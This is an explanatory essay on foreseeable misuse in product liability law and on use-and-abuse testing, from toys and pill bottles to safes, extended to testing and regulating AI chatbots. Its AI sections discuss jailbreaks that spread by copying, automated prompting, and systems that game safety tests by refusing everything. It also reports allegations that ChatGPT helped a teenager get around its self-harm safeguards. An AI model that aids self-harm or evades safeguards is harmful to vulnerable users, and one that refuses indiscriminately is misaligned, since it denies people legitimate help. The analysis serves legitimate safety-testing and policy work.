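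The Court of Appeals restored the verdict. In the majority's view, Fabergé only had to foresee that cologne might come near a flame in an ordinary home, for instance when a person at a dressing table lit a cigarette. It did not have to foresee that somebody would try to scent a candle, as long as the harm fell within a "general field of danger" that the company should have anticipated. Jurors could consider the accident-free record, but it did not decide the case.

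The cost of a warning mattered too. Courts in negligence cases, which turn on whether the maker took reasonable care, weigh the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and gravity of the harm it would prevent. In simplified form, a precaution is worth taking if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × severity of harm

Judges rarely put numbers into this, but doing so shows why a very rare use can still matter. Suppose that printing a warning had cost a tenth of a cent per bottle, and that the award of about $29,700 measures the harm from one burn. The warning would have been worth its cost if it prevented one such burn in every 29.7 million bottles. An expensive redesign would have had to prevent far more accidents to be justified.

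The court also recognized limits. A shoemaker need not warn that shoes two sizes too small will hurt, and nobody needs a warning that a knife cuts. Judge O'Donnell, dissenting, accepted most of the legal principles but pointed out that in earlier cases the use itself had been predictable. In one, the maker of a furniture polish already knew of 32 young children who had swallowed it, ten of whom had died.

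What a maker should foresee can also change as its customers change. In 1959 the same court had ruled that a supplier of ready-mix concrete for professionals could not have foreseen that a homeowner would use it without protecting his skin. The *Moran* opinion notes that the result might now be different, because stores had begun selling ready-mix to amateurs.

### Two American tests for a dangerous design

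*Larsen* and *Moran* were negligence cases. Most American states also apply strict liability to products, which means a court looks at the product's condition and can hold even a careful maker liable. The Illinois Supreme Court explained two tests for a defective design in *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation* (2007).

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is unreasonably dangerous if its risks outweigh its benefits. A court may consider how useful the product is, how likely and serious an injury would be, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable price. It may also consider how well users understand the danger and whether they can avoid it by taking care.

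One night in March 1998, while Susan Calles was out, one of her three-year-old twins, Jenna, started a fire with an Aim N Flame, a lighter with a trigger and an on/off switch. The other twin, Jillian, died in the hospital three weeks later. Calles sued the manufacturer and the distributor, arguing that the lighter should have had a child-resistant safety device. The companies answered that the lighter was meant for adults and had worked exactly as expected.

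The court decided that a child was a foreseeable user, but the lighter still passed the consumer-expectation test. The ordinary consumer of a lighter is an adult, who expects it to produce a flame and expects that a child who gets hold of it may start a fire. A product can therefore pass the test because its danger is well known, even if the maker left out a cheap safety device.

The companies wanted the analysis to stop there, arguing that a lighter is a simple product with an obvious danger. The court refused and applied the risk-utility test. Evidence about the likelihood and gravity of injuries favored Calles, while the lighter's usefulness and the obviousness of the danger favored the companies. The cost of adding a safety device remained in dispute. Calles's expert cited a regulator's estimate of about $0.40 per lighter, while an internal company memo from 1996 apparently put it at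 $0.03.

A safety device might also have created a new danger. The federal regulator had required child-resistant cigarette lighters from 1994, but exempted utility lighters such as the Aim N Flame until 1999. It feared that gas could build up and flash if users had to reset the device between attempts to light it. The court concluded that reasonable people could weigh all this differently and left the decision for trial. The case later settled for $3.5 million, according to the law firm Corboy & Demetrio's *$3.5 Million Settlement for Family of Girl Killed in Fire*.

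Courts in other states give the two tests different weight. Many look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that consumer expectations become one factor in that judgment and are no longer an independent test.

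Under the official comments on section 2, sellers are responsible for uses they can reasonably foresee, but do not have to make a product more expensive to guard against every conceivable abuse. Misuse or alteration by the user does not automatically defeat a claim, but a court can consider it when deciding whether the design was defective, what caused the injury and how to divide responsibility.

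Not every state follows the Restatement. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, says that Minnesota does not require an injured person to prove that a feasible alternative design existed. Maryland accepted strict liability only after its court decided *Moran*. In *Quinn v. GE*, an asbestos case, Justice Watts (2026) held that a person suing in strict liability over a product's design does not have to prove that the maker owed them a duty, though a person suing for negligence does.

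### Users who are unusually sensitive

An allergy or other sensitivity can also hurt a person who uses a product exactly as the maker intended. Under the Restatement's comments, a seller generally has to warn about an ingredient if a "substantial number" of people are allergic to it. The injured person must usually show that the allergy is not unique to them. The comments set no percentage, but the more severe the reaction, the smaller the number that counts as substantial. A seller might have to warn about an ingredient that kills one user in 100,000 but not about one that gives the same share of users a mild rash.

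Judge Fine (2000) dealt with a similar problem in *Green v. Smith & Nephew AHP, Inc.*, a Wisconsin case about a product's design. Linda Green, a hospital technologist, developed an allergy to the latex gloves she wore at work. The gloves contained more of the proteins that cause the allergy than most competing gloves, and their powder made the proteins easier to inhale. Her experts' estimates of how many health workers were sensitive to latex ranged from 5% to 17%. The court ruled that a maker is liable if a defect makes the product unreasonably dangerous to a "not-insignificant percentage" of its users, even if most of them are safe.

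The 5% to 17% figure is for health workers, the gloves' target customers. The share of people harmed would have looked much smaller across the whole population, because most people rarely wear latex gloves.

In 2001 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the judgment against Smith & Nephew, even though almost nobody knew of a link between latex gloves and this kind of allergy when the company made them. The court reasoned that a maker can spread the cost of injuries across its customers through insurance or higher prices. That is a reason to compensate Green, but it does not show that the company should have tested for the allergy. In 2011 the state's legislature adopted a rule closer to the Restatement's, under which a person claiming that a design is defective must show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design existed.

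### Missing guards, ignored warnings and careless users

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court refused to hold a maker responsible for a change it could have foreseen. Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-molding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the molds. The buyer, Plastic Jewel Parts, wanted to mold beads onto a nylon cord, which the gate made impractical, so it cut a hole in the gate. A 17-year-old operator's hand went through the hole and was caught in the machine. There was evidence that Reed-Prentice knew how its customer was using such machines.

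The court held that Reed-Prentice was not liable for the design because the machine had been safe when it left the factory and the buyer had deliberately destroyed a key safety feature. The rule applies however foreseeable the alteration was. It protects a maker from paying for a buyer's decision, but weakens the incentive to design a guard that customers will not want to cut away. In 1998, in a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court softened the rule by holding that a maker may still have to warn people of the danger of using a machine after its guard has been removed.

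Under European law, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. If no other safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change counts as substantial only if the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee it. Foreseeability can therefore matter in Europe in a situation where the New York court ignored it.

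A warning was a sensible remedy in *Moran*, where the product was cologne, which is mostly alcohol, but it is a poor substitute for a safer design if one is available. Guide 51 puts a design that removes the hazard first, then guards, and then information for users, because people may defeat guards and ignore instructions. The Restatement's comments also rank a reasonable safer design above a warning that would leave significant risk. Under the new European directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Terms of use that prohibit the harmful behavior would not, by themselves, protect the maker.

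A court can find a product defective and still hold the injured person partly at fault. The effect of that fault depends on where the person sues. In most American states it reduces the damages, so a person with $100,000 in losses who was 30% at fault would receive $70,000, though many states allow nothing once the person's share of the fault is large enough. Under the European directive, a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability. Maryland's rule in *Moran* was harsher. Any negligence by Nancy Moran that contributed directly to her injury could have ended her claim, but the jury found none.

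### The complaint about hindsight

By the time a court asks what a maker could have foreseen, somebody has been hurt, and the accident may look more predictable than it was. The legal scholar William Prosser, whom the Maryland court quoted, observed that "almost nothing is entirely unforeseeable", since any freakish accident has some slight chance of happening. No event is entirely foreseeable either, because nobody can predict all its details. Whether an accident counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how the court describes it. The same accident is hard to foresee when described as "a teenager pours cologne on a candle to scent it" but easy to foresee when described as "cologne comes near a flame at home".

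The Maryland court chose the broader description, which makes sense for a warning label. One label about flames covers every way the cologne might catch fire, so Fabergé did not need to imagine each of them. The broad description would be less fair if each kind of accident needed its own expensive precaution. The Maryland judges themselves complained that earlier courts had often worked toward the result they wanted, without consistent definitions.

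Some courts have openly accepted hindsight. The Illinois court quoted a California decision that allows a jury to find a design defective if, "through hindsight", it sees excessive preventable danger. Other rules limit the use of hindsight. The Restatement covers only foreseeable risks of a design, and a maker can escape liability under the European directive by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A better product that appears later also does not prove that the old one was defective.

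The complaint is weaker when the maker had received reports of the same accident, as the furniture polish company had. The evidence was less clear in *Calles*, where the distributor admitted facing 25 lawsuits over similar injuries. The suits dated from 1996 to 2000, so some may have come after the fire. The EU's product safety regulation should make such disputes easier to settle, because manufacturers must analyze a product's risks before selling it and keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator can then check which uses they considered before anyone was hurt.

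## How are ordinary products tested for abuse, and who is chosen to abuse them?

After an accident, courts judge whether the way a product was used was foreseeable. For some products, regulators and standards bodies decide this in advance by writing a use-and-abuse test, which imitates rough or wrong handling by likely users. The test specifies who will handle the product or how much force a machine will apply, and which results count as a pass. A manufacturer whose product fails can't easily object that nobody would treat it that way, though it may have raised that objection while officials were drafting the test.

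### Toys

US toy testers use clamps, gauges and a hard floor instead of children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, sets the forces for each age group. *Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys and other articles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the tests for babies up to 18 months old, and the Code repeats them with different figures for toddlers up to 36 months old.

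| Test | Toys for babies | Toys for toddlers |
|---|---|---|
| Drops | 10 from 4.5 feet (1.37 m) | 4 from 3 feet (0.92 m) |
| Bite | 25 pounds of force | 50 pounds |
| Twist | 2 inch-pounds | 3 inch-pounds |
| Pull | 10 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Press | 20 pounds | 25 pounds |

The tests for toddlers' toys use stronger bites and pulls, but the tests for babies' toys use more drops from a greater height. The regulations do not explain these figures, though the extra height may allow for toys that fall from a high chair or an adult's arms.

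These forces are modest, but testers apply them where they do the most damage, as if the imagined child always found the toy's weakest spot. If a tester could twist or press a part in several ways, the 2021 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the way that creates the most severe conditions. Testers also pull the same toy they have just twisted.

The small-parts rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope* (2011) bans a toy for children under three if a part that could choke them comes off in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The test figures depend on the age of the child the toy is meant for, so they don't account for a baby playing with an older child's toy or an older child jumping on a baby's toy.

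### Medicine bottles

A bottle of aspirin needs a child-resistant cap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* repeats the definition that Congress adopted in 1970, which requires child-resistant packaging to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The packaging does not have to keep out every child.

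The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) prescribes the test in detail, including what the tester says. A tester sits with two children aged 42 to 51 months in a place they know, such as their nursery school, hands them identical packages and asks them to open them. The children may bang or pry at the packages, talk to each other and watch each other try. After five minutes, the tester opens another package once, at normal speed and without explaining how. The tester then tells any child who has not yet used their teeth that they may, and both children get another five minutes.

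To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children for the first five minutes and at least 80% for the full ten. Testers begin with 50 children and add more only if the result is unclear:

| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes | Openings in full 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Pass at 3 or fewer, fail at 11 or more | Pass at 5 or fewer, fail at 15 or more |
| 100 | Pass at 10 or fewer, fail at 19 or more | Pass at 15 or fewer, fail at 25 or more |
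| 150 | Pass at 18 or fewer, fail at 26 or more | Pass at 25 or fewer, fail at 35 or more |
| 200 | Pass at 30 or fewer, fail at 31 or more | Pass at 40 or fewer, fail at 41 or more |

Suppose 4 of the first 50 children open a new bottle within five minutes and 8 within ten. Both counts fall between the limits for passing and failing, so the testers bring in another 50 children. The totals rise to 9 and 15 out of 100, and the bottle passes, since 91% of the children had not opened it before the demonstration and 85% had not opened it by the end. The limits for the first 50 children are stricter than 85% and 80% because 50 is a small sample. A bottle that a fifth of all such children could open has about a 5% chance of being opened by five or fewer of the first 50.

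The bottle then goes to 100 adults aged 50 to 70, of whom 70 are women. Each works alone, with only the printed instructions that a customer would get. They have five minutes to open and close one bottle, and then one minute to open and close an identical one. At least 90 must succeed. If 93 do, the bottle passes both tests, and its maker knows that the cap keeps out 85% of the children but also stops 7% of the adults from using it properly. If the maker then stiffens the cap so that only 5 children in 100 get in but only 86 adults succeed, the new bottle fails because too few adults can use it, even though it keeps out more children.

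When a tester can't tell by looking whether adults have closed a package properly, CPSC's procedure is to give the closed packages to children. If the children open more than 20% of them, each opening above that share counts as an adult's failure. Suppose 5 of the 100 adults fail outright and children open 26 of the other 95 packages. Twenty percent of 95 is 19, so the extra 7 openings bring the failures to 12, and the package fails with a score of 88%.

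### The argument over who is a normal adult

Until the 1990s the adult panel consisted of people aged 18 to 45, who had five minutes and no second trial. CPSC explained why it had changed the panel in *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995). Among 800 people aged 18 to 45, between 22% and 64%, depending on the type of package, had difficulty using packages that passed the old test. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42% of them gave difficulty as the reason. Difficulty was also the reason given by 43% of the 389 who had moved the contents to another container and 59% of the 232 who had replaced the cap with an ordinary one.

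Packaging that was hard for adults to open was a danger to children as well as a nuisance to adults. In a study of about 2,000 cases in which children had accidentally swallowed medicine, 18% of the reclosable containers already had their caps off or loose. The EPA, which regulates pesticides, later adopted the panel of older adults too, expecting that easier packages would lead more people to buy child-resistant packaging and use it properly.

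CPSC first proposed a panel aged 60 to 75. An industry group, the Coalition for Responsible Packaging, objected that older people were not the "normal adults" the law referred to. CPSC answered that Congress had meant the broad range of adults without handicaps that hinder their use of such packaging. One commenter proposed trying the package on older people first and excluding anyone who couldn't open it, but CPSC pointed out that every package would then score 100%. CPSC instead gives two ordinary containers to people who fail in the first five minutes, and excludes only those who can't open and close both. The final rule lowered the ages to 50 to 70, and the coalition endorsed it.

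Some commenters also wanted to test only two-year-olds, who account for almost half of the poisonings, or to make the test easier for packages to pass because the panel includes older children. CPSC refused because the law protects all children under five. The panel already leaves out the most capable of them, those aged 52 to 59 months. The test therefore deliberately uses children who are better at opening bottles than the typical child who is poisoned.

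The test has other gaps. It excludes people whose disabilities would interfere with taking part, and no child gets more than ten minutes. Companies also complained that 100 adults were too few to judge a borderline package, and they were right. A package that exactly 90% of such adults could use would pass only about 58% of the time, and one that 85% could use would still pass about one time in ten. CPSC considered testing up to 400 adults but dropped the idea because of the burden on industry.

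### Lighters

The lighter test uses children of the same ages, but about two thirds of them are boys, probably because boys start more of these fires. As CPSC explains, the children handle a surrogate lighter, which has no fuel and gives a sound or visual signal when a real one would have lit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for cigarette lighters* (2011), at least 85% of the panel must fail to operate the surrogate. A lighter passes if no more than 10 of the first 100 children succeed and fails if 19 or more do. If the number is in between, another 100 children try it, and the limit becomes 30 out of 200.

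According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Findings* (2012), children under five who played with lighters started fires that killed about 150 people a year from 1988 to 1990. CPSC expected the rule to cost about $90 million a year and bring benefits of $205 million to $270 million. It rejected a pass mark of 80% because the savings would not have justified the loss of safety, and one of 90% because many firms could not have met it. The 85% it chose is a compromise between preventing fires and what manufacturers could build at the time, not an estimate of how many children can safely be allowed to operate a lighter.

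The lighter rule has no equivalent of the panel of older adults. For adult users, it requires only that the child-resistant mechanism not impair safe operation in normal, convenient use. Yet CPSC foresaw that some adults would find the new lighters awkward and switch to matches, which would cancel part of the benefit. CPSC also left most luxury lighters out of the rule to reduce costs.

### Safes

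The ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), known as UL 687, rates safes by the attack they withstand, because a burglar has tools and may have practiced. A class TL-15 safe resists tools for 15 minutes at the door and front face. A class TXTL-60X6 safe resists torches, explosives and tools for 60 minutes on any side. According to the retailer Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, getting into a TL-15 means opening the door or making a hole of six square inches right through the door or front face.

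A related standard for home gun safes shows how closely testers can define an attacker. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) describes three levels, developed with help from a panel that included industry representatives. At the lowest level, one technician has five minutes and common hand tools. At the second, two technicians have ten minutes and better tools, including hammers of up to eight pounds and pry bars of up to five feet, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. The third level allows even more aggressive tools, and the safe fails if the technicians make a hole of two square inches. Manufacturers choose a level, and buyers can pay for as much protection as they think they need.

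The attackers also get help that most burglars would lack. UL Solutions' *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019) describes two testers who studied a cash machine's lock, hinges and door from the inside before they began, because some thefts are inside jobs. They got in with drills and a sledgehammer in under 11 minutes, and a container that fails like this goes back to the manufacturer for redesign. The time allowed can depend on how people use the product. A machine in service only during business hours faces just five minutes of attack, because its owner empties it every night.

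Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, admired this precision but warned against treating the ratings as forecasts. A government container rated at zero minutes may take an hour or more to open outside the laboratory, and a tool or technique unknown at the time of testing could make any safe much quicker to open. The ratings are mainly useful for comparing safes.

ESSA, a European association of security companies, reviewed more than 50 burglary standards and found that some use risk units instead of minutes. These units are based on how likely a given burglar is to use a tool, considering noise, knowledge and the danger of getting caught.

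### Medical devices

Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices, the manufacturer chooses the test population. The manufacturer describes the intended users and setting, identifies the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, and watches representative users carry them out, looking for use errors. A use error is an action or omission that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. For example, a nurse might enter ten times the right dose because a display is hard to read. The standard sets no pass rate, but manufacturers have to analyze the errors they see and their possible consequences.

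Abnormal use, such as the sabotage in the Johner Institute's list of examples, falls outside this process because it is intentional and no reasonable change to the controls or display could prevent it. Excluding it works fairly well for an infusion pump, since few people who use one want it to fail. The same rule would work poorly for a chatbot, because jailbreaks are intentional by definition, so a developer could label them all abnormal use and test none of them.

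### What AI testers can borrow

The child-resistant packaging test is the most useful model for testing AI systems, because it checks whether the same design keeps children out and lets adults in. A bottle welded shut would keep out every child but fail the test because no adult could open it. A set of harmless requests would likewise expose an AI system that passes a safety test by refusing everything. Testers would have to run the harmful and harmless requests on the same version of the system. Otherwise, a developer could report the safety of a strict version and the helpfulness of a lenient one.

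AI testers can also specify which users a test covers and defend that choice. CPSC said whom the law protected and chose children who would be a hard test for the package, without claiming that a four-year-old was the typical poisoning victim. A chatbot tester who plays a 13-year-old in crisis can make the same kind of argument. That answers the objection "that is not how people use it" better than insisting that the conversation is typical.

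A test can specify an attacker's time, skill and tools just as explicitly. If Meta and its testers had agreed beforehand on levels like those for gun safes, they could have argued about which level a companion chatbot ought to meet instead of whether the testers had tried too hard.

Pass marks fixed in advance would stop both sides from choosing a threshold after seeing the score. But CPSC's pass marks don't suit AI tests. CPSC tolerates a 15% or 20% failure rate because a cap is a backup in case a child gets hold of a bottle that should be out of reach, and because stricter caps would be too hard for adults to open or cost too much. Those reasons don't justify accepting harmful answers to 15% of the requests in a test about suicide.

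### Why prompts are harder to test than bites

Physical abuse of products has limits that hardly change. CPSC published the toy tests in 1975 and last amended them in 1991, and toddlers bite no harder now than they did then. Physical tests can also be ranked by force, so a part that survives a 50-pound bite will normally survive a 25-pound one. Prompts can't be ranked this way. Some systems in the MLCommons tests did better on jailbreaks than on plain requests, so passing the test that looks harder doesn't guarantee passing the easier one.

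People who write prompts also learn from each other. The packaging test allows for a little of this, since the children watch each other and then see a demonstration. But a child who opens a bottle at nursery school doesn't open the bottles in other people's homes, whereas anyone can copy a working jailbreak. If 10,000 hostile users work alone and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, about 10 will succeed. If the first to succeed posts the prompt online, all 10,000 may succeed until the developer blocks it. A test that correctly measured each person's chance of succeeding alone could therefore underestimate the total by a factor of a thousand.

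Attackers can also automate their attempts, a problem that makers of safes faced early. A typical three-number mechanical lock has between about 51,000 and 242,000 effectively distinct combinations, far too many to try by hand. Blaze notes that a commercially available motor attached to the dial can open most such locks overnight or over a weekend. A program that sends prompts to a chatbot needs no access to a building and can run many attempts at once.

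The time a safe's steel door can withstand a drill is irrelevant if an attacker can open its electronic lock. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report on two researchers, Omo and Rowley, who found two ways to open safes fitted with Securam Prologic locks. One exploits a feature meant for locksmiths and needs no special hardware. Omo said it appears to work on almost any lock of that type in the world.

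A use-and-abuse test of an AI system therefore goes out of date faster than a test of a bottle, and testers have to repeat it as new attacks spread. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it for every user at once, which is an advantage over the lock company, which told reporters it had no plans to fix the locks it had already sold. The changed model needs testing again, including on the harmless requests.

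## How are these rules being applied to AI systems?

European lawmakers have copied the idea of foreseeable misuse from product safety law into their rules for AI, but have postponed most of the duties that depend on it. The US Congress has passed nothing similar, so American courts are considering the issue in lawsuits over deaths. No court has yet ruled on whether a chatbot's developer can avoid liability by showing that the user misused it.

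### The European Union's AI Act

Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, whether or not they use AI. For example, an assistant that reads email may receive instructions from somebody else's AI agent. The definition in Guide 51 is similar but doesn't mention other systems. The intended purpose includes what the provider, usually the developer, says in its advertising and instructions, so a company that advertises a chatbot as a homework tutor can't treat homework help as misuse.

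The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behavior, which is circular, and it gives no figure for how likely the behavior has to be. A recital helps a little by using the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which also appears in Guide 51.

The definition matters mainly for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or perform safety functions in medical devices. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires the provider of such a system to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of intended use, estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, evaluate risks that come to light after release, and adopt measures to reduce these risks. Before release, it must test the system against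 metrics and thresholds set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants tells recruiters to read every application themselves. A busy recruiter will predictably read only the top ten. Even though its instructions forbid this, the company has to estimate the consequences, including how many qualified applicants the recruiter would never see.

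However, the duties on misuse are weaker than those on intended use. Article 9 ties the required safety measures to the risks of intended use, and the test thresholds to the intended purpose. According to the recital, providers do not have to train a system further to handle foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, proposes scaling the Act's requirements to the severity and uncertainty of each risk, which would at least justify more work on rare but catastrophic misuse.

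In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would rely on were not ready. The new dates are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
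| New ban on certain systems that make sexual images | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Most high-risk systems released before the relevant date will be exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

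The new ban deals with misuse in more detail than Article 9 does. It covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material. A provider whose system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards also breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A recital extends this to foreseeable ways of getting around the safeguards.

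So a provider can't defend itself merely by pointing out that the user evaded a filter. If thousands of people are copying the same jailbreak, the provider should expect others to copy it too. But the word "reproducible" gives providers some protection, since a tester who obtains one prohibited image in 50,000 attempts, and cannot obtain another, has shown only that the failure is possible. Someone who retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards has probably made a significant technical modification.

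### The code for general-purpose models

A public chatbot that covers any topic is not usually a high-risk system, so Article 9 does not apply to most of the conversations that testers and companies argue about. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing and reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

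The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these obligations. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks.

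Signatories agree to match their tests to how people are expected to use the model. A company that plans to release a model with a web browser and a tool for running code should test it with both. It should also consider how others have built similar models into their products. For risks that involve deliberate misuse, evaluators have to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. If a company expects attackers to retrain a model, it can't rely on tests in which evaluators only type questions.

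These commitments address part of the complaint that a test is unrealistic, because they specify the tools and skills that a realistic test should include. They do not require each kind of input to be as common in Q, the test distribution, as it is in P, the deployment distribution. Matching those frequencies would make little sense in a test for biological weapons risk, since almost every real conversation is about something else. The code is less useful for failures that harm one user at a time. A chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal teenager is not among the four specified risks, and a company could argue that such failures are not systemic.

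### Guidance and bills in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, drafted similar guidance in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advises developers to write threat models, which describe who might attack, what they want, and what skill, access and time they have. It then advises developers to test whether people with comparable resources could get past the safeguards, and to compare the result with what such people could do without the model. NIST published a second draft in January 2025 but had not issued a final version by the end of that year. The guidance is voluntary, but a lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

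In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. As under the Restatement, courts would judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The bill would also settle whether an AI system is a product, which is uncertain because, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out, courts have usually treated software as a service. The bill has not become law.

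A narrower California law took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. It expressly lets them dispute foreseeability and causation, and argue that someone else was at fault, so it does not affect the misuse defense.

### What judges and juries have decided

A major American ruling on chatbots concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design, as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). She dismissed a claim of intentional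 infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

At this point in a case, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence. Other courts may follow Conway's reasoning about products but do not have to.

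A jury did decide how to divide the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a different kind of automation. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

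Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. It had told drivers in the manual to pay attention, and McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that inattention was predictable in a car that appeared to drive itself, and that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. US crash investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers prevent such use.

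In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

The verdict shows that a jury can find a driver mostly responsible and still hold the maker liable for failing to allow for the driver's mistake. It doesn't bind other courts, and the appeal could overturn it. Tesla had an advantage that a chatbot developer may lack, because a driver who looks away from the road breaks a rule that everyone knows. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never accepted any warning or terms from Tesla, and people attacked by a chatbot user are in the same position with respect to the chatbot's developer.

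### What the parties say in the ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI*, by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, says he began using ChatGPT in September 2024, partly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the chatbot displaced his relationships with his family and that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline but never stopped the conversations. According to the original complaint, these systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

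OpenAI responded in a November 2025 filing that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Its defenses included "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It also cited its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said in the filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

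The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). On this view, Raine was making ordinary use of a product designed to keep people talking, and it is called misuse only because of the outcome. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT suggested an innocent explanation that would allow it to answer some of his questions. If a jury accepts that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that he defeated the safeguards on his own.

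Lawyers often plead every defense they might need, because a defendant can lose a defense by leaving it out. The words "unforeseeable use" therefore do not prove that anyone at OpenAI believed such conversations were unforeseeable. The terms of use are weak as a contract, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts and lets a minor's heirs do so after the minor's death. The terms may still help OpenAI argue that Raine shared the fault.

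No judge has ruled on these defenses. In February 2026 a California court combined *Raine* with similar cases and put challenges to the complaints on hold (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). OpenAI's legal responsibility was still an open question on December 1 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* courtroom report, 2026). In a separate case about a murder-suicide, a federal judge refused to wait for the state courts (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*), but that ruling concerned only procedure.

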